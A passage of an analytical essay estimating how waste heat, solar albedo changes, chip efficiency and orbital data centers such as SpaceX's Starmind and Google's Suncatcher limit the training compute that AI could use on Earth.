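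These solar figures leave out the effect of air and clouds, which block some of the light the ground reflects before it reaches space. Covering the ground with panels therefore adds somewhat less heat than the formula gives. The figures also leave out losses from heat, wiring and power conversion, which typically reduce a solar field's output by 15% to 25% of its rating. Including these losses raises the desert figure to about 1.2 or 1.3 watts.

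### What solar farms have done to albedo

Measurements at solar farms support a figure of around one watt of extra heat per watt of electricity in deserts, though the spread is wide. Stern and colleagues put the albedo of the Israeli field at 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the surrounding desert. Dividing that drop by the field's efficiency of 5.8% gives 3.6 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity. Restrictions on equipment height kept them from measuring the field's albedo directly, so they calculated it from drone images of panels, sunlit soil and shade. The field's old panels also raise the result; panels rated at 20% would lower it to 2.7. Their figures for Germany and Panama, where the ground is darker, imply 0.7 and 0.9 watts.

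Satellites have recorded much smaller changes. Xu and colleagues found that albedo fell by an average of 0.016 overall and 0.025 on barren land, with a maximum drop of 0.088 at a farm in Arabia. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* (2024) reports a median drop of 0.013 at 352 sites, much less than climate models had assumed. If a farm converts 8% of the sunlight on its land to electricity, a drop of 0.025 adds only 0.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. The satellite figures may be too low, because each pixel of the albedo images that Xu and colleagues used is 500 meters across and can include bare land as well as panels.

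Two studies in the American Southwest fall in between. Fan and Huang (2020), in *Satellite-observed changes of surface spectral reflectances due to solar farming*, found that one farm reflected 20% to 25% less light than before. *A mosaic of microclimates* cites a field study in Arizona in which albedo fell from 0.31 to 0.20. At 8% efficiency, that drop would mean 1.4 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity. One watt is a reasonable round figure for deserts, uncertain by about a factor of three either way.

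Local temperatures are a poor guide to this global effect. In *The Photovoltaic Heat Island Effect*, Barron-Gafford, Minor and colleagues (2016) found that the air over an Arizona solar plant was regularly 3 to 4 degrees warmer at night than the air over nearby desert. Xu and colleagues measured surface temperature instead and found that solar farms lowered it by an average of 0.5 degrees during the day and 0.2 at night. In Israel, Stern and colleagues found no significant temperature difference at midday in summer, even though the solar field passed about 160 watts per square meter more heat to the air than the desert did. Wind can keep a surface cool by carrying heat away from it, but that heat still has to leave the planet.

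### Solar farms the size of countries

Climate models can test the effect of solar farms far larger than any that exist. Lu (2022), in *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate, vegetation cover*, presented simulations in which panels covered 20% or 50% of the Sahara:

| Share of the Sahara covered | Power (terawatts) | Local warming (degrees) | Global warming (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
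| 20% | 91 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 218 | 2.5 | 0.39 |

If about 590 terawatts of sustained heat warm Earth by one degree, the smaller farm warms it as much as 94 terawatts of waste heat would, and the larger farm as much as 230 terawatts. Both work out to just over one watt of heat per watt of electricity, very close to the result of the desert calculation. The close match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in climate feedbacks alone would allow anything from about 0.5 to 1.6 watts, and the simulated warming also reflects changes in rainfall, vegetation and sea ice.

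The side effects may matter more than the average warming. In Lu's simulations, the darker desert heated the air above it and drew in rain, so plants spread across North Africa. *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara increase* (Li, Kalnay and colleagues, 2018) had already described this greening. Rain belts also shifted, bringing drought to the Amazon, and the Arctic lost sea ice. If the new plants grew tall enough to shade the panels, the larger farm's output could fall from 218 to 189 terawatts. The simulations left out desert dust, which affects albedo and fertilizes distant land.

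Giant solar farms could also reduce one another's output. *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2024) simulates how a Saharan farm would change cloud cover worldwide. In The Conversation's *Gigantic solar farms of the future might impact how much solar power*, the researchers explain that covering 20% of the Sahara would make southern Europe, India and eastern China cloudier and Scandinavia sunnier. The changes in solar power were a few percent at most, and covering 5% of the desert had almost no global effect.

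Models disagree about whether solar panels warm or cool deserts. *Impact Of Solar Panels On Global Climate* (2015) describes a simulation in which panels cooled the regions around them by exporting energy as electricity. Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015) puts the cooling at nearly 2 degrees in deserts, while cities that used the electricity warmed by more than 1 degree. Panel efficiency helps explain the disagreement. In Samanta and Rehfeld's *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (2026), inefficient panels warmed the surface, while highly efficient ones cooled it.

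Two solar panels of the same size and albedo absorb the same amount of sunlight, and all of it eventually becomes heat, whatever their efficiency. The more efficient panel releases more of that heat where people use the electricity. Higher efficiency still helps because a data center then needs fewer panels.

### Reducing the heat

Solar power now prevents far more warming than it causes because it replaces fossil fuels. Stern and colleagues estimate that the Israeli field would take about 2.5 years to offset the warming from its darker surface if it replaced the world's average mix of fossil fuels. But this benefit shrinks as electricity gets cleaner. *Assessing the dual radiative consequences of urban PV integration* (2025) estimates that urban panels on a low-carbon grid take 623 days to offset their warming. Panels built to power new data centers in a world without fossil fuels would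 replace no emissions, so nothing would offset their heat.

Cowern and Ahn suggest solar panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use. In their idealized cell, a mirror behind a thin active layer reflects 90% of that light back out. With a suitable band gap, the cell turns about 55% to 65% of the energy it absorbs into electricity and reflects more sunlight than typical ground, so covering land with such cells would cool the planet. Cowern and Ahn assume that every photon with energy above the band gap delivers the full band-gap energy, which real cells cannot achieve.

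A simpler remedy is to whiten other surfaces. Cowern and Ahn estimate that panels with 50% efficiency would need a white area only about a tenth as large as the panels, but their own equation implies a larger area. Black panels on ground with an albedo of 0.3 absorb an extra 30% of the sunlight that falls on them. Under equally strong sunlight, offsetting this would require whitening an area at least 30% as large as the panels, even if the surface went from perfectly black to perfectly white.

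"Thermodynamic Limits on AI Training Compute and the Case for a Planetary Ceiling" also considers ocean thermal plants, which run on the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water. These plants convert only about 6% of the heat they draw from the surface, so for each watt of electricity they move nearly 16 watts of heat into the deep ocean. This would cool the surface for a long time, but the heat would eventually come back up.

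The table compares energy sources by the heat they add per watt of electricity. It leaves out the 5% to 40% of electricity lost in storage, which would raise the solar figures for a data center that runs all night. Hydropower adds almost no heat only if the reservoir does not flood bright land, since Stern and colleagues give reservoirs an albedo of just 0.08.

| Energy source | Extra heat per watt of electricity (watts) | Main assumption |
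|---|---|---|
| Geothermal | More than 3 | Lower efficiency than a nuclear plant |
| Nuclear fission or steam-driven fusion | About 3 | 35% efficiency |
| Coal or gas | 2 to 3, plus greenhouse warming | 35% to 50% efficiency |
| Solar panels on bright desert | About 1 | Ground albedo 0.3, panel albedo 0.1, 20% efficiency |
| Solar panels on grassland | About 0.5 | Ground albedo 0.2, same panels |
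| Perfect black panels | 0.3 | Balbi and Lingam's formula |
| Solar panels on forest or ocean | −0.2 to 0.2 | Ground albedo 0.06 to 0.14, same panels |
| Wind, hydropower and tides | About 0 | The energy would have become heat anyway |
| Ocean thermal plants | About −16, temporarily | 6% efficiency |

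## How large the ceiling is

The planetary ceiling is the most training compute that a one-year run on Earth could use if it received an entire heat budget or energy supply. The heat budget for one degree of warming is 600 terawatts, or 1.9 × 10^22 joules over a year. With chips at the CMOS limit, that is enough energy for 9 × 10^37 FLOP. The table gives the ceiling for other budgets and efficiency levels.

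| Power available for one year | Terawatts | Best chips now (10^13 FLOP per joule) | CMOS limit (4.7 × 10^15) | Landauer limit (3 × 10^19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use | 20 | 6 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Heat budget for one degree | 600 | 2 × 10^35 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^41 |
| Panels at 20% over the whole Earth | 19,000 | 6 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^43 |
| All intercepted sunlight | 174,000 | 5 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^44 |

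Within the one-degree budget, training compute could grow about 8.6 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the best current chips, 11.3 at the CMOS limit and 15.1 at the Landauer limit.

Chip efficiency affects the ceiling much more than the amount of warming accepted. Accepting six degrees of warming instead of one would raise the ceiling about sixfold, whereas chips at the Landauer limit would be three million times as efficient as the best present chips. Chip efficiency is also the larger source of uncertainty. For one degree of warming and chips at the CMOS limit, the range for climate feedbacks puts the ceiling between 4 × 10^37 and 1.4 × 10^38 FLOP, while the fivefold uncertainty in the CMOS limit itself puts it between 2 × 10^37 and 4 × 10^38 FLOP.

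### A run of 10^40 FLOP

A one-year run of 10^40 FLOP on today's best chips would draw 32 million terawatts, which is about 180 times all the sunlight that strikes Earth and far more than any power supply on the planet could provide.

At the CMOS limit, the run would need about 67,000 terawatts, less than half of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Only 94,000 terawatts reach land and sea, and an ideal stack of solar cells could convert about two-thirds of that, or 63,000 terawatts, so even perfect panels covering the whole planet would fall just short. Fusion plants would not help, because the computers alone would release more than 42,000 terawatts of heat, the highest climate-model estimate of the threshold for a runaway greenhouse. Even if CMOS chips were five times as efficient as the central estimate, the run would need ordinary panels over about 70% of the planet.

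At the Landauer limit, the same run would need only about 11 terawatts. That is half of the world's present energy use and nearly twice its expected electricity use in 2050, but the heat would warm Earth by only about 0.02 degrees.

Whether a run of 10^40 FLOP is feasible therefore depends on how many FLOP chips can perform per joule. To stay within 600 terawatts, they would have to perform 5.3 × 10^17, about 110 times the CMOS limit. By Ho and colleagues' error range, that is nearly three standard deviations above their central estimate. The best adiabatic gates that Frank and Edwards modeled would fall short by a factor of about 15, even before counting the extra switches for uncomputing, so a run of this size would need a kind of computer that nobody has built.

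### What one developer could command

These figures assume that a single training run uses all the compute Earth could host in a year, so they are also limits on that total. In practice, one run gets a small part of the total because many developers share the world's chips, and each also uses chips for experiments and for answering users' questions.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. At full 16-bit speed, the running chips could perform 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Its entire fleet could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year,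 a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Only a small part of the research half goes into training finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Multiplying OpenAI's 11% of the world's chips by one half and then by 9.6% gives about 0.5% of the world's AI compute for its final runs.

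That figure is rough. It covers all of OpenAI's final runs in a year, so a single run would get less. But Denain and Wu measured spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The next table applies this share to the one-degree ceiling at the CMOS limit. It also allows for losses like those in Grok 4's data center and for the heat that nuclear plants release.

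| Adjustment | Multiply by | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None: all 600 terawatts go to chips at peak efficiency | 1 | 9 × 10^37 |
| Facility overheads and idle chips | 0.31 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Heat rejected at nuclear plants | 0.35 | 1 × 10^37 |
| One developer's final runs | 0.005 | 5 × 10^34 |

Desert solar power adds about one watt of heat per watt of electricity, so the third adjustment doesn't apply to it and the result is about 1.4 × 10^35 FLOP. With or without solar, the ceiling for a company in OpenAI's present position is about three orders of magnitude below the planet's.

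The last adjustment is the most likely to change. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, expand a third faster than the total, and have about 80% of it within five years. A developer could also put much more of its compute into one training run.

Even at the Landauer limit, whether a 10^40 FLOP training run fits within the heat budget depends on its share of the world's AI compute. With losses like Grok 4's, the run would draw 34 terawatts instead of 11, or about 6% of the budget. If that were only 0.5% of the world's AI compute, as it is at present, AI as a whole would use nearly 7,000 terawatts, enough to warm Earth by more than ten degrees.

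### Which limit comes first

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* ranks physical limits by how far energy demand would have to grow to reach them. Demand would reach the limit of sunlight at about 9,000 times present energy use, and waste heat would raise Earth to the boiling point of water at about 22,000 times. The deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for fusion, would run out much later.

The boiling figure is too high by about a factor of two because the calculation starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth would balance absorbed sunlight without a greenhouse effect, instead of the actual 288. The order is also misleading, because in Leconte and colleagues' climate model the runaway greenhouse would begin at 600 to 700 times present energy use, so any energy source that adds new heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before demand matched the sunlight.

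Fusion is the clearest case of an energy source that heat would limit. The same paper puts the energy in ocean deuterium at 1.6 × 10^31 joules, enough to supply 600 terawatts for about 800 million years. Steam-driven plants would turn about 210 of those terawatts into electricity, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^37 FLOP at the CMOS limit.

Fission has the same heat limit but much less fuel. In today's reactors, the known uranium resources listed in the paper would provide 600 terawatts of heat for less than four months. Breeder reactors, which convert the common form of uranium into fuel, could get roughly 60 times as much energy from the same resources, enough for almost two decades. Heat therefore limits fission before fuel does only if breeders work at scale or people extract uranium from seawater. Fossil fuels could supply 600 terawatts for about 34 years, but the carbon dioxide would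 warm Earth far more than the waste heat would.

For solar power, the first limit depends on where the panels are:

| Source | Electricity within the one-degree heat budget (terawatts) | Limit that comes first | Ceiling at the CMOS limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-driven fusion | 210 | Heat | 3 × 10^37 |
| Fission in today's reactors | 210 | Known uranium | 9 × 10^36 |
| Solar on bright desert | 600 | Land, with heat close behind | 9 × 10^37 |
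| Solar on the whole ocean | No heat limit | Damage to marine life | 2 × 10^39 |
| Wind | No heat limit | Supply, perhaps 100 terawatts | 10^37 |

Generating 600 terawatts in the desert with ordinary panel spacing would take about 31 million square kilometers, roughly the area of Africa. Darkening that much ground would also use up about all of the one-degree heat budget. Habitat loss and shifted rain belts, which Lu's simulations showed for much smaller farms, would probably cause serious problems at a smaller scale.

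Covering the whole Earth with solar panels would give a ceiling of 3 × 10^39 FLOP at the CMOS limit, and might warm the planet surprisingly little. Panels on land would produce about 5,500 terawatts of electricity and add perhaps 2,700 terawatts of heat, if the ground they covered were on average as dark as grassland. Panels on the sea would produce 13,500 terawatts of electricity and reflect slightly more sunlight than the water did, which would remove about as much heat as the land panels added. But almost nothing that depends on sunlight could live under the panels, so the whole-Earth figure is only an upper bound on supply.

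Communication between chips might limit the size of a single run before any of these physical limits do. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this constraint. Training has to perform its updates in order, and each update has to go through the network's layers in order. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic in each step but not the time signals take to travel. In this model, for a three-month run with 2024 technology, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting when the run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP, and runs beyond about 10^31 FLOP are infeasible.

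At the ceiling, a run of 9 × 10^37 FLOP would train a model with roughly 9 × 10^17 parameters on 1.7 × 10^19 tokens, by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At four million tokens per update, the run would need more than four trillion updates, or one every 7 microseconds. Light travels about two kilometers in that time. If the data centers covered 1% of Earth's surface, light would take about 8 milliseconds to cross the area, so each update would have to process at least a thousand times as many tokens.

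Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections between chips could raise the limit they describe by up to two orders of magnitude. Going further would take larger updates and models with fewer, wider layers, which may be hard to achieve. Unlike the heat limit, this one depends on how people train models, so better methods could raise it.

### Forethought's tally

In a 2025 note, Forethought estimates that there are about 23 orders of magnitude of room for growth, with about 6 from more efficient chips, 5 from energy on Earth and 12 from better software. It adds up these sources rather than starting from a heat budget. The hardware figures cover all the world's AI chips together, so they can be compared with the planetary ceiling before any adjustment for one developer's share.

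Forethought assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives the 5 orders of magnitude from energy (300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders before rounding). A 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about 60,000 terawatts, or 64% of all the sunlight that reaches land and sea, which is close to the theoretical maximum for solar cells.

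This estimate counts the energy people could capture, with no limit on heat. Limiting the warming from that heat to one degree would allow energy use to grow only about 30-fold if each unit of energy added a unit of heat, as desert solar roughly does. The energy term would then shrink from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 3.5. If chips also stopped improving at the CMOS limit, the chip term would fall from 6.5 orders to 2.7. Together, these limits would reduce the room for growth in hardware from 12 orders of magnitude to about 6, and software would account for two-thirds of the remaining total.

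### Why capability could keep growing

The software term accounts for developers finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the FLOP to reach the same performance, researchers count it as a tenfold gain in effective compute. A ceiling on FLOP limits the number of operations in a run but not how much a model learns from each one.

Forethought bases its estimate of 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement on the human brain. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, which suggests that software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. It adds 4 to 10 more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain did not evolve for efficient learning. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

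The assumption about GPT-6 looks too high. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed nearly two years at full 16-bit speed to perform 10^29 FLOP. If we start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the gap to a human lifetime is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint falls to about 10 orders. The 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain are more speculative. They imply that a developer could someday train a system with human-level abilities with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. Even the higher figure would take about 3 kilowatt-hours on today's best chips.

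Past progress has been fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2- to 6-fold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10-fold, from individual estimates between 2 and 400, but describes the method as quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the work on the CMOS limit, gives a best guess of 10-fold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

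At those rates, better software could quickly make up for a shortage of FLOP. The one-degree ceiling at the CMOS limit is about 110 times too low for a run of 10^40 FLOP. Software would close that gap in about two years if it improved tenfold a year, or about seven if it improved twofold. A developer could then use 9 × 10^37 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that used to require 10^40.

This assumes that software would keep improving after compute stopped growing, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger runs. An earlier estimate put a decade of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the measured progress came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.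 Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that save more compute as runs get larger, and those savings would stop growing at a ceiling. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

Better training data is another likely source of progress, and it may depend less on scale. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT learned from the larger model, which someone had to train first. Such gains reduce the compute needed to copy existing abilities but do less to help the largest training runs produce new ones.

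AI systems could also speed up software research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether this could make progress accelerate with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. For this to happen, AI would have to become able to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people would limit the pace. It would also have to do more research per unit of compute, because automation would otherwise only divide the same chips among more tasks.

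Each requirement concerns a limit on how much research can be done, one set by AI and the other by the tasks left to humans. For each, Tadepalli estimated how many times the limit doubles when past research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates only if both numbers exceed 1. The central estimates were 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the efficiency figure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations.

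The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Compute for experiments and training runs would also be scarce at a ceiling, so the true odds of acceleration there may be lower. If either number were below 1, software would still improve, but more and more slowly.

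## Computing in space

The argument's fourth premise is that the computers stay on Earth, since a heat limit on Earth would not otherwise limit training compute. Several companies now plan orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry computers, run on sunlight and shed heat by radiation. In November 2026 the United States approved a network of up to a million of these satellites.

### How much of the heat reaches Earth

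A satellite that computes in orbit and sends down only the results leaves most of its heat in space, because data carry almost no energy. In Google's design for an orbital data center, a laser link carrying nearly 10 terabits a second delivers about a quarter of a milliwatt to the receiver (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

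Beaming solar power down to computers on the ground, an idea that Isaac Asimov used in a 1941 story, would not have this advantage. The computers would turn all of their power into heat on Earth, and the receiving station would lose some power as heat. The collectors would mostly catch sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet, so nearly all of this heat would be new to Earth. Each watt of electricity would add a little over one watt of heat, about as much as solar panels on bright desert add.

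Computing in low orbit also heats Earth, because the planet fills nearly a third of the sky at an altitude of 550 kilometers. The cost model in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) assumes that Earth takes up about a quarter of a radiator's view, so about a quarter of the heat the radiator emits goes toward Earth. The same fraction applies to heat from the satellite's solar panels. A panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and converts 25% of it to electricity takes in 3.6 watts for every watt of electricity, and the satellite eventually radiates all of it. About 0.9 watts of that reach Earth, nearly as much as desert solar panels add. The warming would be somewhat smaller, because the upper atmosphere would absorb part of this heat and could radiate it back to space more easily than the ground could.

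Data centers in higher orbits would heat Earth less. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, Earth fills about 0.6% of the sky, so each watt of electricity would add about 0.02 watts of heat to Earth. The best low orbits follow the line between day and night, where satellites are almost always in sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect these orbits to have room for terawatts of computing, far less than the 600-terawatt heat budget. Low-orbit data centers would therefore run out of room long before they warmed Earth much.

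Launching the satellites also releases heat. Forethought estimates that one launch of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, uses about 4,500 tons of oxygen and methane. If 1,000 tons of that is methane, burning it releases about 5 × 10^13 joules. The 150 tons of satellites on board would use that much energy in about eight weeks, at the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX plans. Over a five-year life, the launch adds only about 3% to the energy the satellites use.

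### Cooling in a vacuum

Surfaces in a vacuum radiate heat, as Earth itself does, although critics have argued, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*, that space traps heat inside objects. At 370 kelvin (97°C), an ideal surface sheds σT⁴, or about 1,060 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so shedding one terawatt would take about 470 square kilometers of panel. Solar panels that supplied the terawatt at 25% efficiency would need much more area, about 2,900 square kilometers.

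The temperature of 370 kelvin (97°C) comes from a remark by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, about what AI chips can withstand. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, used it to estimate radiator sizes and concluded that passive cooling looked plausible for a 100-kilowatt satellite. That temperature is probably too high. Forethought points out that current chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C and the coolant has to be cooler, perhaps 40 to 60°C. Real radiators also absorb some heat from the Sun and Earth. With both corrections, a panel at 40°C sheds 866 watts per square meter, counting both sides, and a terawatt would need about 1,150 square kilometers of panels.

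A radiator's weight matters more than its area because it has to be launched. The radiators on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, partly because they run very cold. Forethought estimates that thin carbon-fiber panels at 20 to 40°C could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram. Nobody has flown such panels at scale, and NASA's ground tests of a similar material imply about 90 watts per kilogram.

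Experience with computers in orbit is limited but shows that heat is a practical constraint. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat and available energy limited computing on BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite. In another of their tests, overheating interrupted a running AI model, whose work then had to be recovered. An orbital data center would need radiators large enough to keep its chips running continuously.

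### Starmind and Suncatcher

SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, applied in January 2026 to operate up to a million data center satellites, a network it now calls Starmind. The company described the network as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that would use the full power of its star, according to a February public notice from the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses satellite radio links (FCC, 2026).

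The commission approved the plan on 25 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) gives the deadlines in the order:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in operation |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX loses the authorization if it misses its deadlines. The commission accepted its plan for avoiding debris below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX must file a further application before it can use higher orbits. Every six months it must report close approaches, changes of course and failed satellites, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). The approval covers only radio frequencies for backup links and for controlling the satellites, which will mainly communicate by laser, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America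 and the world'*.

Accounts of the satellite differ because the design has changed. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists an average of 120 kilowatts for computing, and New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives a radiator area of 110 square meters. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026) describes a larger version with an average of 175 kilowatts and 158 square meters of radiator. Both versions have about 1,100 watts of computing power per square meter of radiator. By Forethought's formula, two-sided panels would shed that much heat at about 57°C, so the planned radiators are a plausible size.

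At 175 kilowatts each, a million satellites would draw 175 gigawatts, which is 0.03% of the heat budget for one degree and 15 orders of magnitude less than the Sun's output. Each satellite would carry 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX and NVIDI Unveil Kyber Galaxy*, Nvidia rates the system at up to 3.6 × 10^18 4-bit FLOP per second for running finished models. At Rubin's lower training speed, a satellite would perform 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about the same as Rubin chips on Earth. The full network could perform about 8 × 10^31 FLOP in a year, which is 160,000 times the training compute of Grok 4 but eight orders of magnitude less than 10^40.

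Google's Suncatcher project is at an earlier stage. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, at an altitude of 650 kilometers. Neighbors would fly 100 to 200 meters apart, close enough for very fast laser links. The cluster would change shape twice per orbit as each satellite followed its own path, but gravity would largely hold it together, so the satellites would need little fuel. In October 2026 Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

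Global waste heat does not appear to be a reason for these plans. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites demand for AI computing, abundant sunlight and radiative cooling. The company's Starmind page adds that electricity is increasingly hard to find on Earth. Forethought reports waits of up to five years for grid connections in many parts of the United States. It also cites an industry estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

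### What it would cost

A solar panel in the best low orbits produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs almost no batteries. The saving has to pay for the launch. Forethought compared the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, the expected life of the satellites:

| Data center | Cost over five years (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
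| On Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| On Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 |
| On Earth, off the grid with batteries | 42.5 |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today. At $250, solar power in orbit would cost about as much as a reliable off-grid supply on Earth, but the whole data center would still cost more than one on Earth. The two would cost the same at around $100. At $50, solar power in orbit would be cheaper than any present source on Earth. The $100 and $50 cases also assume lighter equipment. Even the $50 case saves only 18% compared with the best option on Earth, because the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in either place.

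Forethought calculates that launching on Starship would cost about $93 per kilogram if each rocket flew ten times and $51 if it flew 25 times. SpaceX has flown individual Falcon boosters, which are smaller, more than 25 times, but it discards Falcon's upper stages. To reuse Starship's upper stage, it must bring the stage back from orbit intact. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reports that SpaceX recently caught one of these upper stages at its launch tower, although the booster from the same flight exploded. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimate launch prices from SpaceX's past record, which shows the price falling about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. If this trend continued, the price would reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035, twice what Forethought considers necessary for parity.

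In Forethought's first two orbital cases, radiators account for 8% to 13% of a satellite's mass and about 2% to 4.5% of the total cost, which is less than data centers on Earth spend on cooling. The cost of cooling depends mostly on launch prices. If radiators got no better than those on the space station, they would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, but only $1.7 billion at $50.

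Failed chips are a larger expense. Technicians can replace them on Earth, but a failed chip in orbit leaves its share of the panels and radiators idle. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing capacity a year, or 38% over five years, and adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That seems cautious, because a fleet with those losses would still average about 80% of its original capacity, and 25% more satellites would make up the difference. But the real failure rate in orbit is unknown and could be higher. Chips in orbit are also poor security for a loan, because lenders could hardly repossess them. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that lenders had accepted Nvidia chips as collateral for much of a $43 billion loan package to SpaceX.

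The number of launches is the most obvious obstacle to Starmind's schedule. At 70 kilowatts per ton, a 175-kilowatt satellite weighs 2.5 tons, so a million would take nearly 17,000 Starship flights, and replacing them every five years would take more than 3,300 flights a year. US aviation regulators had approved only 145 Starship launches a year when Forethought wrote, enough to sustain about 44,000 satellites, or 8 gigawatts. SpaceX's record for orbital launches with any rocket is 165 in a year, but Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026). In a stock market filing quoted by van Berkel, SpaceX concedes that the timeline for large-scale deployment "may be difficult or impossible to determine."

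Forethought expects orbital data centers to have no meaningful share of AI compute before 2030, but considers it credible that they could host much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s.

### Why training is harder to move than running models

A single satellite can answer users' questions on its own if the model fits on its chips. A frontier training run must combine results from thousands of racks at every update, which requires moving far more data than present satellite links can carry. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centers to run trained models, at least at first. Nvidia also describes them as extra capacity for running models.

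Van Berkel compared the bandwidth of 8,000 racks on the ground with that of 8,000 satellites of similar power. If each rack trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model on different text, all the racks must average their corrections after each step. On the ground, layers of switches can carry 28,800 terabytes per second between one half of the racks and the other. Each satellite would have laser links only to its nearest neighbors. With Starlink's current links, a flat grid of satellites could carry 2.25 terabytes per second between its two halves, and a cube-shaped cluster could carry 10.

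With a million tokens per update, the racks perform about 500,000 FLOP for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. At 10 terabytes per second, the cube of satellites could sustain only 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, 400 times slower than the 2 × 10^21 on the ground. The flat grid would be about 1,800 times slower. Van Berkel concludes that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, though he calls this a rough indication.

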